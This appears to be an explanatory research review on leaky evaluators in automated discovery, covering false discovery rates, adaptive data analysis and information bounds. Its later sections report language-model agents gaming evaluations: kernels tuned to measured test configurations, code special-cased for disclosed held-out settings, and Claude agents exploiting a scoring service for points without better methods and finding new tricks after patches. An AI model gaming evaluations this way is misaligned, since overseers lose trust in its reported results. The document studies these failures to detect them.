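# Leaky evaluators in automated discovery: how knowledge of outcomes produces false findings, and how to detect it

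## What is a leaky evaluator, and what is a false admission?

An automated discovery system is a program that generates many candidate findings, such as genes that might predict a disease or rules that might predict share prices, scores each one against data and keeps those that score well. Some candidates will fit the data by luck. Statisticians can correct for this when the list of candidates is fixed in advance, but the usual correction fails when the data used to certify a finding also helped to shape it. An evaluator is leaky if it lets this happen and doesn't correct for it.

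To see the difference, suppose a model proposes 100 trading signals, each a rule for guessing whether a share index will rise or fall tomorrow. All 100 are noise, unrelated to the index and to one another. An evaluator tests each signal on the same two years of past prices and accepts any whose score would be reached by chance less than 5% of the time. About five will pass. Anyone who knows that 100 signals were tested can see that chance alone would explain those five.

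Now suppose the model reads the 100 scores before it proposes again. Roughly half the signals did a little better than chance and half a little worse. The model reverses the ones that did worse, so that "buy" becomes "sell", and averages all 100 into one composite signal. Every signal in the composite now does better than chance on the test data. A typical noise score lies about 0.8 standard deviations from zero, and 100 signals with positive scores of that size combine into a composite with a score of about 8, where 1.6 was enough to pass. The composite is still noise and will do no better than chance next year. The model can also build 100 different composites, each from a random 50 of the original signals, and practically all of them will pass. The evaluator's false acceptance rate has risen from about 5% to nearly 100%, even though it computed every score correctly.

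Nakkiran and Błasiok (2018), in *The Generic Holdout*, give a formal version of this example, which statisticians know as Freedman's paradox. Their analyst tests many variables one at a time against an unrelated outcome, looks at the correlations, and then tests a single combination of the variables, giving each the sign of its correlation. The combination passes even though the analyst collected enough data for the full number of tests under the standard correction. Nakkiran and Błasiok see this as the mistake of an honest scientist who was not careful enough.

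### The terms

A *candidate* is anything a search puts forward for acceptance, such as a hypothesis, a trading signal, a program or a training method. The *proposer* is the person, script or model that generates candidates. The *evaluator* is the procedure that scores candidates and decides which to accept; some papers call it a judge, a referee or a gate. *Admission* is the evaluator's decision to accept a candidate as a real finding.

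A *null candidate* has no real effect, like each of the 100 signals above. A *false admission* is an accepted candidate that lacks the effect it was accepted for. Studies define that lack differently. *Propose, Don't Judge* (Qu, Chen and Wang, 2026), which compares evaluators of investment signals, counts an admission as false when the signal's later predictive power falls below a fixed threshold of usefulness, so a weak but real signal can be a false admission.

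A *holdout* is data that researchers set aside during the search so they can test the results on it. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a predictor built without the holdout is independent of it, so its score there is a valid estimate of how it will do on new data. But *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) points out that once an analyst has used the holdout, any further hypothesis tested on it depends on the earlier results. In the example, the two years of prices were a good holdout for the first 100 signals but useless for the composite, even though the file had not changed.

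For this reason, Meiklejohn (2026), in *The Holdout Is a One-Way Door*, describes a holdout as "a promise about unavailable information". The promise applies to a particular claim. A developer who has tuned a song recogniser on a concert recording can no longer use that recording to validate the recogniser or any later version that inherits the tuning. The developer can still use it as a holdout for an unrelated question, such as how to remove crowd noise, as long as none of the choices made for that question came from the old result.

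People often confuse two error rates. The *false-positive rate* is the share of null candidates that the evaluator admits. The *false-discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of admitted candidates that are false. Storey and Tibshirani (2003), in *Statistical significance for genomewide studies*, stress that readers can infer little about a list of findings from a 5% false-positive rate, because it is a percentage of the null candidates, not of the admitted ones on the list.

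Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, gives an example of tests on 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work and 900 do nothing. The test detects a working drug 80% of the time, so at the 5% level it admits 80 working drugs and 45 useless ones. The false-positive rate is 5%, but the FDR is 45 out of 125, or 36%. If half the drugs had worked, the FDR would have been about 6%. If none had, as in Colquhoun's case of homeopathic pills identical to the placebo, every positive result would be false. Likewise, the evaluator admits five of the 100 noise signals, which matches its 5% false-positive rate, and all five admissions are false.

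Colquhoun assumes a flawless test, so even an evaluator without leaks has an FDR of 36% when good candidates are scarce. Leakage raises the FDR by letting through more of the null candidates than the nominal 5%. If a leak let 20% of the useless drugs pass, the same 1,000 tests would admit 180 of them alongside the 80 that work, and the FDR would be 69%.

### Four routes from the outcomes to the decision

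*Leakage* occurs when the certifying outcomes influence the candidate, the proposer or the admission rule in a way that the rule does not account for. The word comes from data mining, where *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defined it as the introduction of information about the target that should not legitimately be available. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, also count a test sample that does not represent the population of interest. The routes below do not include this fault, because it can occur without any outcome influencing the decision.

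**The proposer sees test results.** This happened with the composite signal. It can happen through a report alone, without access to the raw data. Meiklejohn imagines a developer who learns from the holdout that a recogniser confuses two songs, adds a rhythmic feature to tell them apart and runs the holdout again. The holdout labels changed the system even though they were never used in training. An agent that reads the evaluation report and then proposes the next candidate is in the same position.

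Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, found an open channel of this kind in Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two programs that take a research task from idea to written paper. Each program has an internal reward mechanism that picks which experiments to report. The mechanism had access to test scores and favoured experiments that did well on them, even when the training and validation results were weak. Luo and colleagues call this "post-hoc selection bias". They use "data leakage" only for test data that gets into training, which they did not observe in either program.

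**The candidate contains the outcome.** This can happen even if the proposer has read nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted hypertension partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. In finance the usual form is *look-ahead*, the use of information that was not available at the date of the supposed decision. If one of the 100 signals predicted Tuesday's movement from an average that included Tuesday's closing price, it would score very well, but no trader could have used it.

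Outcome information can also leak in smaller amounts. A researcher who chooses the input variables on the full data set, before splitting off the test portion, has already used the test portion to build the candidate. Meiklejohn's own project had a less obvious leak. Each row of the data held a pair of concert performances, and no pair appeared on both sides of the split. But a single performance could appear in both a training pair and a held-out pair, so the model was tested partly on performances it had been trained on.

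**The test data was in the model's training text.** A language model's training text may include the outcomes on which its ideas are later tested. If the training text of the model in the example covers the two test years, the model may have learned that the index fell sharply in a certain spring, and may propose signals that trigger a sale in those weeks without ever seeing a test report. Qu and colleagues call this knowledge-cutoff leakage. A live run excludes it, since no model can have been trained on prices that do not exist yet, but a replay of past years may not. Luo and colleagues considered contamination of existing data sets almost inevitable, and for their tests they invented a puzzle about strings of coloured shapes that no web page could have contained. Models used as judges can have the same problem. A model may rate a hypothesis as plausible because it was trained on the paper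 that reported the result.

**The admission rule changes, or stops, depending on the results so far.** An evaluator can leak even if it tells the proposer nothing. Qu and colleagues describe how investors commonly recompute the test every day once 60 days of results are in, and admit the signal on the first day it clears the 5% bar. The score of a pure-noise signal fluctuates, so testing it every day gives it a more than 5% chance of clearing the bar at least once. Lowering the bar for candidates that have waited a long time has a similar effect, as does adjusting a model until its result looks acceptable. The leak comes from using a bar meant for a single test on repeated tests. Some tests can be read every day without this problem because their bar accounts for the daily readings from the start.

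### Leakage and selection effects

In the first round of the example, before the model had read any scores, the best of 100 noise scores will be about 2.5. If that score is reported as though only one signal had been tried, it looks like a finding. This is a *selection effect*, meaning that the best score rises with the number of candidates tried, even when every score is correct and nobody has peeked.

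Picking the winner is fine as long as the evaluation corrects for the selection. One way is to require a higher score. The best-known method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tries. For a search through 100 noise signals, this raises the required score from about 1.6 to about 3.3, and the search will then admit one or more of them only about one time in twenty. The other way is to test the winner on prices that weren't used in the search. If the winner is noise, it has the same 5% chance of passing that test as any other noise signal.

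The composite, at 8, easily clears the stricter bar. Dwork and colleagues explain that multiple tests are easy to correct for when the whole set of hypotheses is known and independent of the holdout, but that such corrections do not apply when the choice of hypothesis depends on earlier results. Counting tries shows how many opportunities there were for a lucky result, but the composite owes very little to luck, because the model assembled it from the answers. Fresh data would expose it, but repeated sampling uses up the data. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that an analyst who takes a new sample for each of *m* adaptive steps has, on average, only about one *m*-th of the data for each.

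In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) use fishing to illustrate the difference between selection and leakage. Reporting only the largest catch from dozens of fishing trips is a selection problem. If someone stocked the pond beforehand, the problem is leakage, and counting the trips will not help. For selection, they prescribe corrections for multiple tests and committing to a hypothesis in advance. For leakage, they prescribe independent verification.

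They place the border somewhat differently, since they treat repeated peeking and hypotheses formed after seeing the results as kinds of selection. There is a good case for including peeking, because a statistician who knows the schedule of looks can work out the right threshold, and an evaluator that uses it no longer leaks. Including hypotheses formed after the fact is harder to defend, because nobody can list the hypotheses the analyst would have formed had the data come out otherwise.

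In a running system, no sharp boundary separates the two problems. If a program tries ten training methods and keeps the one with the best test score, a correction for ten tries would account for that selection. But if the program then uses the winner as the starting point for the next ten methods, the test scores have influenced the new candidates, and correcting only for the number of tries is no longer enough.

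### Why automation raises the stakes

People have long made these mistakes by hand. Automation mostly increases the number of tries and reduces how much of the process anyone watches. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, observes that an agent refining trading strategies in a loop runs dozens of backtests (trials on past prices) before its operator sees a single number. In the study by Qu and colleagues, one search run submitted about 490 candidates. An agent that reads each verdict before choosing its next proposal can adapt every try to the results of earlier ones, and an operator who sees only the final score cannot tell how many tries there were or what the agent learned from them.

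The proposer and the evaluator also tend to be the same agent. By Qu and colleagues' count, about twenty-five agent systems for finding investment signals appeared in the eighteen months to mid-2026. In every system they examined, one agent generated the candidates, tested them and chose which to keep.

Automated checks only partly solve the problem, because the same leak can affect them. In Meiklejohn's project, one integrity check compared a recorded value with a value recomputed from a stored baseline. Both values came from the same contaminated computation, so their match was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be.

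## Why does leaked information raise the number of false admissions, and by how much?

Suppose a proposer tries 20 versions of each candidate on the test data and submits only the best one. The evaluator applies its usual 5% threshold, as though there had been only one version. If the candidate is null and the versions are independent, each version fails with probability 0.95, and all 20 fail with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The null candidate therefore passes with probability of about 0.64 instead of 0.05.

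Apply this to the 1,000 drugs of the previous section, of which 100 work. About 577 of the 900 useless drugs now pass. So do practically all of the working ones, since a drug that passes one test 80% of the time will almost certainly pass at least one of 20. The FDR is 577 out of 677, or 85%, up from 36%. The same arithmetic for other numbers of versions gives:

| Versions tried per candidate | Null candidates that pass | Real candidates that pass | FDR |
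|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 36% |
| 2 | 10% | 96% | 48% |
| 5 | 23% | almost 100% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | almost 100% | 78% |
| 20 | 64% | almost 100% | 85% |
| 100 | 99% | almost 100% | 90% |

Most of the rise in the false discovery rate (FDR) comes from the first few versions. With five versions, two in three admissions are already false. The FDR levels off at 90% because 90% of the drugs are useless, and an evaluator that admits nearly every drug admits useless ones in about that proportion.

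In practice, versions of a candidate are rarely independent, because they run on the same data and differ in only a few settings. The more they overlap, the closer the pass rate of a null candidate stays to 5%. A Bonferroni correction for 20 tries would keep that rate at or below 5%, but the evaluator receives only one submission and counts it as one try.

### Testing on the data that picked the winner

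Mahato and Dhungana (2026) simulated this situation in *ProxyGuard*, which studies stand-in data. For example, a hospital that cannot share its patient table might release a synthetic one, and researchers need to know whether a method developed on the synthetic table will work on real patients. A stand-in is valid if the resulting losses on the real target data stay below limits that the researchers fixed in advance. The simulation used 20 stand-ins with three limits each, and every stand-in was invalid by construction, so any acceptance was a false admission.

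A selection rule picked the stand-in with the strongest apparent evidence on the target data. When Mahato and Dhungana tested that stand-in on the same data, it passed in 2,173 of 5,000 trials, or 43.46%. When they tested it once on target data not used in the choice, it passed in 154 trials, or 3.08%. When they used the original data but corrected for all 20 tests with Holm's method, a refinement of the Bonferroni correction, the pass rate was 2.4%.

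The 43% is lower than the 64% calculated above mainly because a single test passed an invalid stand-in about 3% of the time, not the nominal 5%. At 3%, the simple formula predicts at least one pass in 20 independent tries about 46% of the time, which is close to the simulated result. In a related run, Mahato and Dhungana used no statistical test to allow for chance and accepted any stand-in whose measured losses fell below the limits. At least one invalid stand-in got through in every trial.

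### Repeated looks at one test

A single candidate can also be tested repeatedly, as when the investors in the previous section recompute a test every day until it clears the bar. Statisticians worked out the error rate of this practice in the 1960s, with clinical trials in mind. If the bar is the usual two-sided 5% threshold, 1.96 standard deviations from zero, a null candidate passes about 14% of the time with five looks at the data and about 19% with ten. These figures assume normally distributed data and equally spaced looks.

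Separate tests on fresh data would give error rates of 23% and 40%. Repeated looks at one growing data set raise the error rate less because they overlap. Nine tenths of the data at the tenth look were already there at the ninth. But the error rate never levels off. Kamitani and Shirakawa cite the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem under which the largest swings of a null score grow like √(2 ln ln *t*), where *t* is the amount of data. This is about 2.0 after a thousand observations and 2.3 after a million. Despite this slow growth, the score eventually passes any fixed threshold, so an evaluator that keeps looking for long enough will admit every null candidate.

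Errors also accumulate when every test uses new data, if the threshold stays the same. In another simulation, Mahato and Dhungana gave each new candidate its own batch of 250 records and tested it at the 5% level. The chance of having accepted at least one invalid candidate was 27% after 10 rounds and 80% after 50. When they tightened the threshold from round to round so that the permitted error over all rounds added up to 5%, that chance stayed near 3%, but a valid candidate that arrived in round 50 passed only 65% of the time.

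### From counting tries to counting bits

This arithmetic does not apply to the composite signal from the previous section, which passed even the Bonferroni threshold because the model had built it from the scores.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* calculates in an appendix how fast this inflation grows. An analyst has *n* records with *d* attributes, all noise, and combines the attributes as the model combined its signals, giving each one equal weight and the sign of its average in the data. The true average of any such combination is zero, but on the analyst's data the expected average is √(2*d*/(π*n*)). The standard error of one noise attribute is 1/√*n*, so the combination is expected to be √(2*d*/π) standard errors above zero. That is about 8 for 100 attributes, the same as for the composite signal, and about 80 for 10,000 attributes, whereas the best single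 attribute out of 10,000 would score just under 4.

The number of composites the analyst might have submitted explains the gap. A hundred signs can come out in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, about 10³⁰, and each gives a different composite. The data determined which one the analyst submitted, so it is in effect the best of 10³⁰ candidates, even though nearly all of them were never written down.

Dwork and colleagues turned this observation into a general rule. If everything the analyst has learned from the data fits into *k* bits (yes-or-no answers), the analyst could have learned at most 2ᵏ different things, so the next step has at most 2ᵏ possible versions. If each version, taken alone, would mislead with probability β, the chance that the one actually used misleads is at most 2ᵏβ. This bound is a Bonferroni correction over all the possible versions, and it holds however the data are distributed.

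The correction is strict but usable. To keep the error at 5% after ten yes-or-no replies, an evaluator has to test at a significance level of 0.05/1,024, which raises the required score from about 1.6 to about 3.9. After 100 replies, the required score is about 11.7. If the model in the example had seen only the signs of the 100 scores, this threshold would have excluded the composite, which scored 8.

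### The feedback-bit bound

*Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a language model that improves programs in a loop. An evaluator holds *N* test configurations, which are settings to run a program in, such as an input size, drawn at random from the population of configurations that matter. A candidate's measured score is its average over the *N* configurations, and its true score is its average over the whole population. Individual scores lie in a range of width *B*. The evaluator replies to each submission, and *k* is the number of bits all the replies together can carry. In the simplest loop, each reply is one bit indicating whether the new program beat the current best.

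Gallego's theorem gives a safety margin *r*:

*r* = *B* √( ((*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2*N*) )

With probability at least 1 − β, no program submitted during the run has a true score more than *r* below its measured score. So if the evaluator admits only programs whose measured score exceeds the required level by more than *r*, the probability of any false admission during the run is at most β, however the proposer chooses its programs.

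The proof starts by fixing the proposer's own random choices. The first program it submits then does not depend on the test data, and the second depends only on the first reply. The programs the proposer could submit therefore form a tree, with the first program at the root and a branch for each possible reply, leading to the program it would submit after that reply. With *k* bits of replies, the tree holds at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ programs, counting the one the search started from. All of these programs are determined before the evaluator draws any configurations.

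By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of *N* independent scores for a program fixed in advance exceeds the true value by more than *r* with probability at most exp(−2*N r*²/*B*²). Setting this bound equal to β/2ᵏ⁺¹ and solving for *r* gives the formula. The chances of an overshoot anywhere in the tree then add up to at most β. This covers the actual run because, whichever branches it follows, it submits only programs from the tree. Gallego had the proof checked in the proof assistant Lean, taking Hoeffding's inequality as given.

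Gallego's example has ten rounds with a one-bit reply in each, three test configurations and β = 0.05. The numerator inside the root is 11 × 0.693 + 3.0 = 10.6 and the denominator is 6, so *r* is about 1.33*B*. Scores can differ by at most *B*, so a margin of 1.33*B* is too large to certify any difference between them. The evaluator would need about 530 configurations to bring the margin down to 0.1*B*.

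Detailed replies widen the margin much more. Gallego's own system returned a 64-bit number for each of the three configurations in every round, or 1,920 bits over ten rounds, which makes the margin 14.9*B*. Under the formula, certifying a score to within 0.1*B* would then take about 67,000 configurations, compared with about 185 if the system returned no replies. Each extra bit adds about 35 configurations at that precision.

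Scores can still be right when the margin is useless, because the formula covers the worst possible proposer. In Gallego's experiments with graphics-processor programs, most of the improvements found with three configurations carried over to a configuration the search had never used. But in such a case the score itself gives the evaluator no guarantee.

### Can a proposer really gain that much?

Gallego shows that this pessimistic bound has the right rate of growth by constructing a proposer that uses only one-bit comparisons and inflates its score about as fast as the bound allows.

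The construction needs an assumption that Gallego calls richness. A program must be able to recognise which of *m* equally common types of configuration it is running on, and there must be programs that score σ above a base score on any chosen types and σ below it on others. The proposer groups the types in pairs. For each pair, it submits a program that does well on the first type and badly on the second, and asks how it compares with one that always gets the base score. The reply shows which of the two types happens to be more common among the evaluator's *N* configurations. After *m*/2 replies, the proposer writes a final program that does well on the more common type in every pair and badly on the other.

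In the population the two types in each pair are equally common, so the gains and losses cancel and the final program's true score is exactly the base score. Its measured score is higher by at least (σ/8)√(*m*/*N*) on average, provided *m* is no more than a quarter of *N*. The proposer used *k* = *m*/2 bits, so the inflation grows as √(*k*/*N*), the same rate as in the safety margin. With 48 configurations and 12 types, six one-bit replies guarantee an average inflation of at least about 3 points on a 100-point scale. In Gallego's simulation the inflation was 14 points.

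Richness is a mild assumption when the candidates are programs. A program usually has to read the input size or a similar parameter to run, and one "if" statement is enough to treat a particular value of it differently. Richness would be a much stronger assumption for a trading rule with two adjustable numbers.

A program that can recognise configurations only by naming them one at a time gains little from leaked information when there are too many to name. Gallego compares two ways to test a cryptographic program. One varies the modulus, a number that standards bodies have fixed at a handful of values, so a few branches cover them all. The other varies the input size over roughly 100,000 possible values. With 2,048 configurations and 128 branches, the attack on the modulus inflated the score by about 0.14σ in simulation, while no strategy of naming sizes can gain more than about 0.018σ on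 average. That bound doesn't apply to a program that sorts sizes into ranges, which can still tell "common" from "rare". In one of Gallego's simulations, sorting sizes this way inflated the score more than 40 times as much as naming them individually.

The idea of a fingerprinting attack predates Gallego's work. Hardt and Ullman in 2014, and Steinke and Ullman in 2015, asked how many questions about a data set any evaluator can answer accurately when each question may depend on earlier answers. Dwork and colleagues summarise the results: under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient procedure can handle more than about *n*² questions on *n* records against an adversary who knows the true distribution. These limits apply even to an evaluator that deliberately blurs its answers, whereas Gallego's attack targets one that reports every comparison truthfully. Both kinds of result require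 a proposer that can ask a wide range of questions. The earlier work assumed this range, while in Gallego's experiments language models wrote programs of the required kind without being told to exploit the test.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* notes that the number of records needed to answer *m* questions grows only with the logarithm of *m* if the questions are fixed in advance. If the questions can depend on earlier answers and the evaluator gives exact averages, the number needed grows in proportion to *m*.

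### Information that reaches the choice

The feedback-bit bound counts every bit a reply could carry, whether or not the proposer uses it. A 64-bit score counts as 64 bits even if the proposer checks only whether it went up. In *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, Russo and Zou (2015) measure only the information that influences what gets reported.

In their model an analyst could report any of *m* results, φ₁ to φₘ, whose true values are μ₁ to μₘ. After looking at the data the analyst reports one of them, number *T*. The average error this choice introduces satisfies

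|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ √(2 *I*(*T*; φ))

where σ describes the size of the noise in each result. *I*(*T*; φ) is the mutual information between the choice and the results, a measure of how much the one reveals about the other. If each result is an average over *n* records with noise σ per record, the bound becomes σ√(2*I*/*n*), which has the same shape as Gallego's.

If an analyst decides in advance what to report, or explores one half of the data and reports a result from an independent half, the mutual information is zero and there is no bias. Picking the largest of *m* equally noisy null results gives *I* = ln *m* and a bias of at most σ√(2 ln *m*). Russo and Zou note that the bias is close to this limit when *m* is large. Picking at random among the top *m*₀ results lowers the limit to σ√(2 ln(*m*/*m*₀)). For 100 noise signals, the limit is 3.0σ when the analyst picks the largest and 2.1σ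 when the analyst picks at random from the top ten.

The formula also covers the composite signal. Building the composite from the answers means choosing one of 2¹⁰⁰ composites by the signs of the scores. This uses 100 × ln 2, or about 69 units of information, compared with 4.6 for the honest selection of a winner. The formula therefore limits the composite's bias to 11.8 standard deviations, and the composite reached 8.

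Russo and Zou use an imagined researcher, Bob, to explain why some data exploration is fairly harmless. Bob is looking for genes linked to weight loss. He plots average gene activity at three visits, decides to focus on the last two, drops the genes with low activity and reports the gene most closely correlated with weight change. Every step depends on the data, but the plot of averages reveals little about the noise in any single gene's correlation, so it should add much less bias than the final pick. If one gene's real effect is much stronger than the others', the final pick also carries little information about the noise in this sample, because Bob would pick that gene in nearly any repetition of the study.

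Mutual information is a finer measure of leakage than the number of bits sent, but it is harder to obtain. An evaluator can count the bits it sent, whereas nobody can read the mutual information off a log, because it depends on how the choice would have varied over repetitions of the study, and there is usually only one study. The mutual-information bound also limits an average error, while an admission rule requires a limit on the probability of a false pass. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) shows how to convert a limit on mutual information into a corrected significance level, which improves substantially on Russo and Zou's own correction.

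Finally, the formula assumes that extreme noise is rare. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) extends the approach to measurements with more frequent extremes and finds that mutual information is no longer the right quantity for them, so it uses other measures of dependence. This matters for financial returns, where extreme days are common. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* concludes more generally from this whole line of work that limiting the information earlier analyses reveal also limits the bias in later ones.

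### How often does a null candidate look convincing?

The bounds say how far a score can rise. What a reader of the results wants to know is how much an admission should change one's mind. Kamitani and Shirakawa answer with the likelihood ratio, written Λ:

Λ = Pr(convincing | effect present) / Pr(convincing | effect absent)

The odds that an effect is real after it passes a test are the odds beforehand multiplied by Λ. For the drugs, the odds beforehand are 1 to 9. A clean test passes 80% of working drugs and 5% of useless ones, so Λ is 16 and the odds become 16 to 9, which is the same 36% FDR as before. When each submission is the best of 20 versions, nearly every working drug passes, but so do 64% of the useless ones. Λ falls to about 1.6, and the odds that an admitted drug works fall to about 1.6 to 9.

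The numerator cannot rise above 1, so Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that Λ depends nearly entirely on the denominator. They illustrate this with assumed numbers from their own field, the reconstruction of images from brain activity. If the test is whether a reconstructed picture looks realistic, a genuine reconstruction might pass 95% of the time and a spurious one 90% of the time, because the image generator makes realistic pictures whatever the brain data contain. Λ is then about 1.06, so passing is almost no evidence that the reconstruction is genuine. If the test is instead to pick out the image the person saw from among 100, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1% of the time, which gives a Λ of 90 for the same picture.

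They put selection and leakage into one expression for the denominator. Let *g* be the chance that one clean analysis looks convincing when the effect is absent, *m* the effective number of independent analyses, λ the degree of leakage, from 0 to 1, and *s* the chance that a leaked analysis looks convincing when the effect is absent. Then

Pr(convincing | effect absent) ≈ 1 − (1 − *g*_λ)ᵐ, where *g*_λ = (1 − λ)*g* + λ*s*

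With no leakage and *g* = 0.05, this is the best-of-*m* formula from the start of the section, and the probability exceeds one half at about 14 tries. If one analysis in ten leaks and a leaked analysis passes 90% of the time, a single try on a null candidate passes with probability 0.135 instead of 0.05. That increase alone raises the FDR for the drugs from 36% to about 60%. With 20 tries, the probability that at least one passes is 0.94, compared with 0.64 without leakage.

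The expression assumes that each analysis leaks independently, which is often not the case. If all 20 analyses share a file that outcome data may have contaminated, either all of them leak or none do. With a one-in-ten chance of contamination, a null candidate passes about 68% of the time. This average is lower than it would be with independent leaks, but it combines many runs with no leak and a few in which nearly every candidate passes.

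When the probabilities are small, the overestimate of the evidence, measured on a logarithmic scale, is the sum of three parts, which come from selection, leakage and the audience's misjudgment of the range of possible outputs. A reader who sees a detailed picture or a fluent paper may treat it as one hit among a million possibilities, when the generator produces something equally convincing one time in fifty with no effect present. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's example, the reader believes the result carries about 20 bits of evidence. Misjudging the range of possible outputs accounts for 14 of them and picking the best of 20 analyses for another 4, which leaves 1.4 bits, or a Λ of less than 3.

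By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, nothing computed from the recorded data alone can contain more information about the effect than the data do. Sharpening an image therefore adds no evidence, and neither does a favourable verdict from a second model that sees only the first model's output. This limit does not apply when the answer leaks, because the output is then no longer computed from the data alone. The output can match the answer closely even when the data contain no information about it.

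Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend measuring the denominator directly, by running the whole procedure, including selection, on data where the effect is known to be absent and counting how often the result still looks convincing. They do not offer their expression as a way to compute a correction, because *m* has no unique value when nobody can list all the analyses that might have been tried, and λ is at least as hard to determine.

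## What happens when the proposer sees test outcomes?

The feedback-bit bound covers the worst possible proposer, so it doesn't show how much damage an ordinary language model does when it uses test scores to improve a program. Gallego measured that damage in August 2026 on kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors.

Three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) worked on 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography. The goal of each search is to make a working program faster. In every round the model reads the task description, the best program so far and the latest test results, and writes a new version. A test harness runs that version on a few configurations, typically three input sizes, checks the answers, and compares the speed with the hardware's maximum. The new version replaces the current best only if its average score is higher.

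After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the final program once on a configuration held out of the feedback, such as a new input size, a different modulus or differently distributed data. The task descriptions required programs to work for any such setting.

Of 65 searches, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. Sixteen of those 53 programs (30%) did not keep that gain on the held-out configuration: ten ran slower than the original, two gave wrong answers, and four ran at about the original speed. An evaluator that relied on the measured scores would have accepted all 53.

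### Why the gains did not carry over

Nine of the sixteen programs were tuned for the measured case at the expense of other cases. In one cryptographic task, every measured configuration used polynomials of degree 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for degree 2 and left a slow general path for everything else. Its program ran at 8.14 times the original speed on the measured configurations, but at 0.90 times the original speed on the held-out configuration, which had degree 3.

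Two programs contained errors in code that the search never ran. Gemini achieved a 36.5-fold speedup on one task, but it used a wrong constant in the arithmetic for a number system that only the held-out configuration used. No test ran that code, so the error had no effect during the search. GPT-5.5 got the constant right on the same task and kept a 27-fold speedup on the held-out configuration.

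Three programs had no special case for any configuration, but their whole approach suited the measured data. For a task that sorts points into buckets, Gemini's program assumed the points would be spread evenly, as they were in the measured data. In the held-out data, a single bucket received about 38% of the traffic, and the speedup fell from 6.87-fold to 1.02-fold.

In the remaining two cases, the programs were real improvements, but at the held-out size the original already ran close to the hardware's limit, so no program could have been much faster.

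The sixteen failures exclude Gallego's fourth type, because those programs passed the held-out test. Three task descriptions had disclosed the held-out configuration by mistake, and four winning programs contained a section written specifically for it. Gallego counts these four as successes when calculating the 30% failure rate. Leaving out the two benign cases lowers that rate to 14 of 53, or 26%. Then counting the four programs as failures would raise it to 34%, though the experiment described below suggests that most of them would have passed without the disclosure.

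These rates are rough. Gallego ran each combination of task and model once, on one type of chip. With only 53 wins, the underlying rate could be between about 20% and 44% from sampling error alone. A language model assigned the failure types, and a second model that graded the same cases blind agreed on 15 of 21.

Gallego also repeated three of the Opus searches. The degree-2 task failed again by almost exactly the same margin, although the new program had no special path for degree 2 and favoured the number system used in the measured configurations. The second search again produced a program that carried over, and the third found no improvement. Chance therefore partly determines which shortcut a search finds and whether it finds a gain.

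### Removing the disclosed answers

The mistaken disclosures let Gallego run a controlled experiment. All three models worked on the three affected tasks again, once with the original description and once with every mention of the held-out configuration removed and nothing else changed.

Four of the nine winning programs had a section written for the held-out configuration when it was disclosed. All four sections disappeared without the disclosure, which is good evidence that the descriptions had prompted them.

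The overall pass rate hardly changed. Seven of nine programs passed the held-out test with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. In three of the four cases where the special section disappeared, the new program still ran more than ten times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration. In those three cases, that configuration differed from the measured ones only in settings such as message width, so a good general program could handle it without the answer the models had copied.

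The fourth case was a task from Kyber, an encryption standard, in which the held-out modulus changes the arithmetic. With the disclosure, GPT-5.5's program appeared to be 2.31 times as fast as the original on the held-out configuration. Without the disclosure, its program was slower than the original, running at 0.68 times the speed, because GPT-5.5 had tuned it to the measured modulus.

The other two models moved in the opposite direction on the same task:

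| Kyber task, held-out speed relative to the original | Disclosed | Disclosure removed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | wrong answers | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | 0.68 |

Neither Opus nor Gemini wrote a section of code for the held-out modulus in either condition, so their changes in speed probably reflect ordinary variation between searches. That variation is as large as the change for GPT-5.5, so its two speeds alone would not show that the disclosure mattered. The code is stronger evidence, because in the disclosed run GPT-5.5 wrote a section for the held-out modulus and the held-out test ran that section.

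Removing a disclosure protects a test only if the model can't guess what was removed. On a task about hash functions, GPT-5.5 wrote a section of its program for the held-out width of 32 bytes even when the description didn't mention it, since 32 bytes is a standard size. It also tuned the program for the other widths, and the gain carried over in full.

### Unlimited access to the test score

Gallego's models never saw a held-out result. In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described agents that could request their test score any number of times.

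The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgments. This stands in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered. It is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred.

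Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues removed all training and test labels from the agents' working environments. Agents sent their predictions to a remote service, which returned a score. The scores still revealed some information about the labels, and some agents used the scoring service to gain points without finding a better method. The researchers had not predicted the tricks they found, and when they patched the environment, the agents came up with new ones.

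Wen and colleagues found that capping the number of submissions suppressed the behaviour only when the cap was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and returned to the same tricks. This fits the feedback-bit bound, since a cap limits the number of replies but not the information in each one, and a score given to three decimal places can carry about ten bits.

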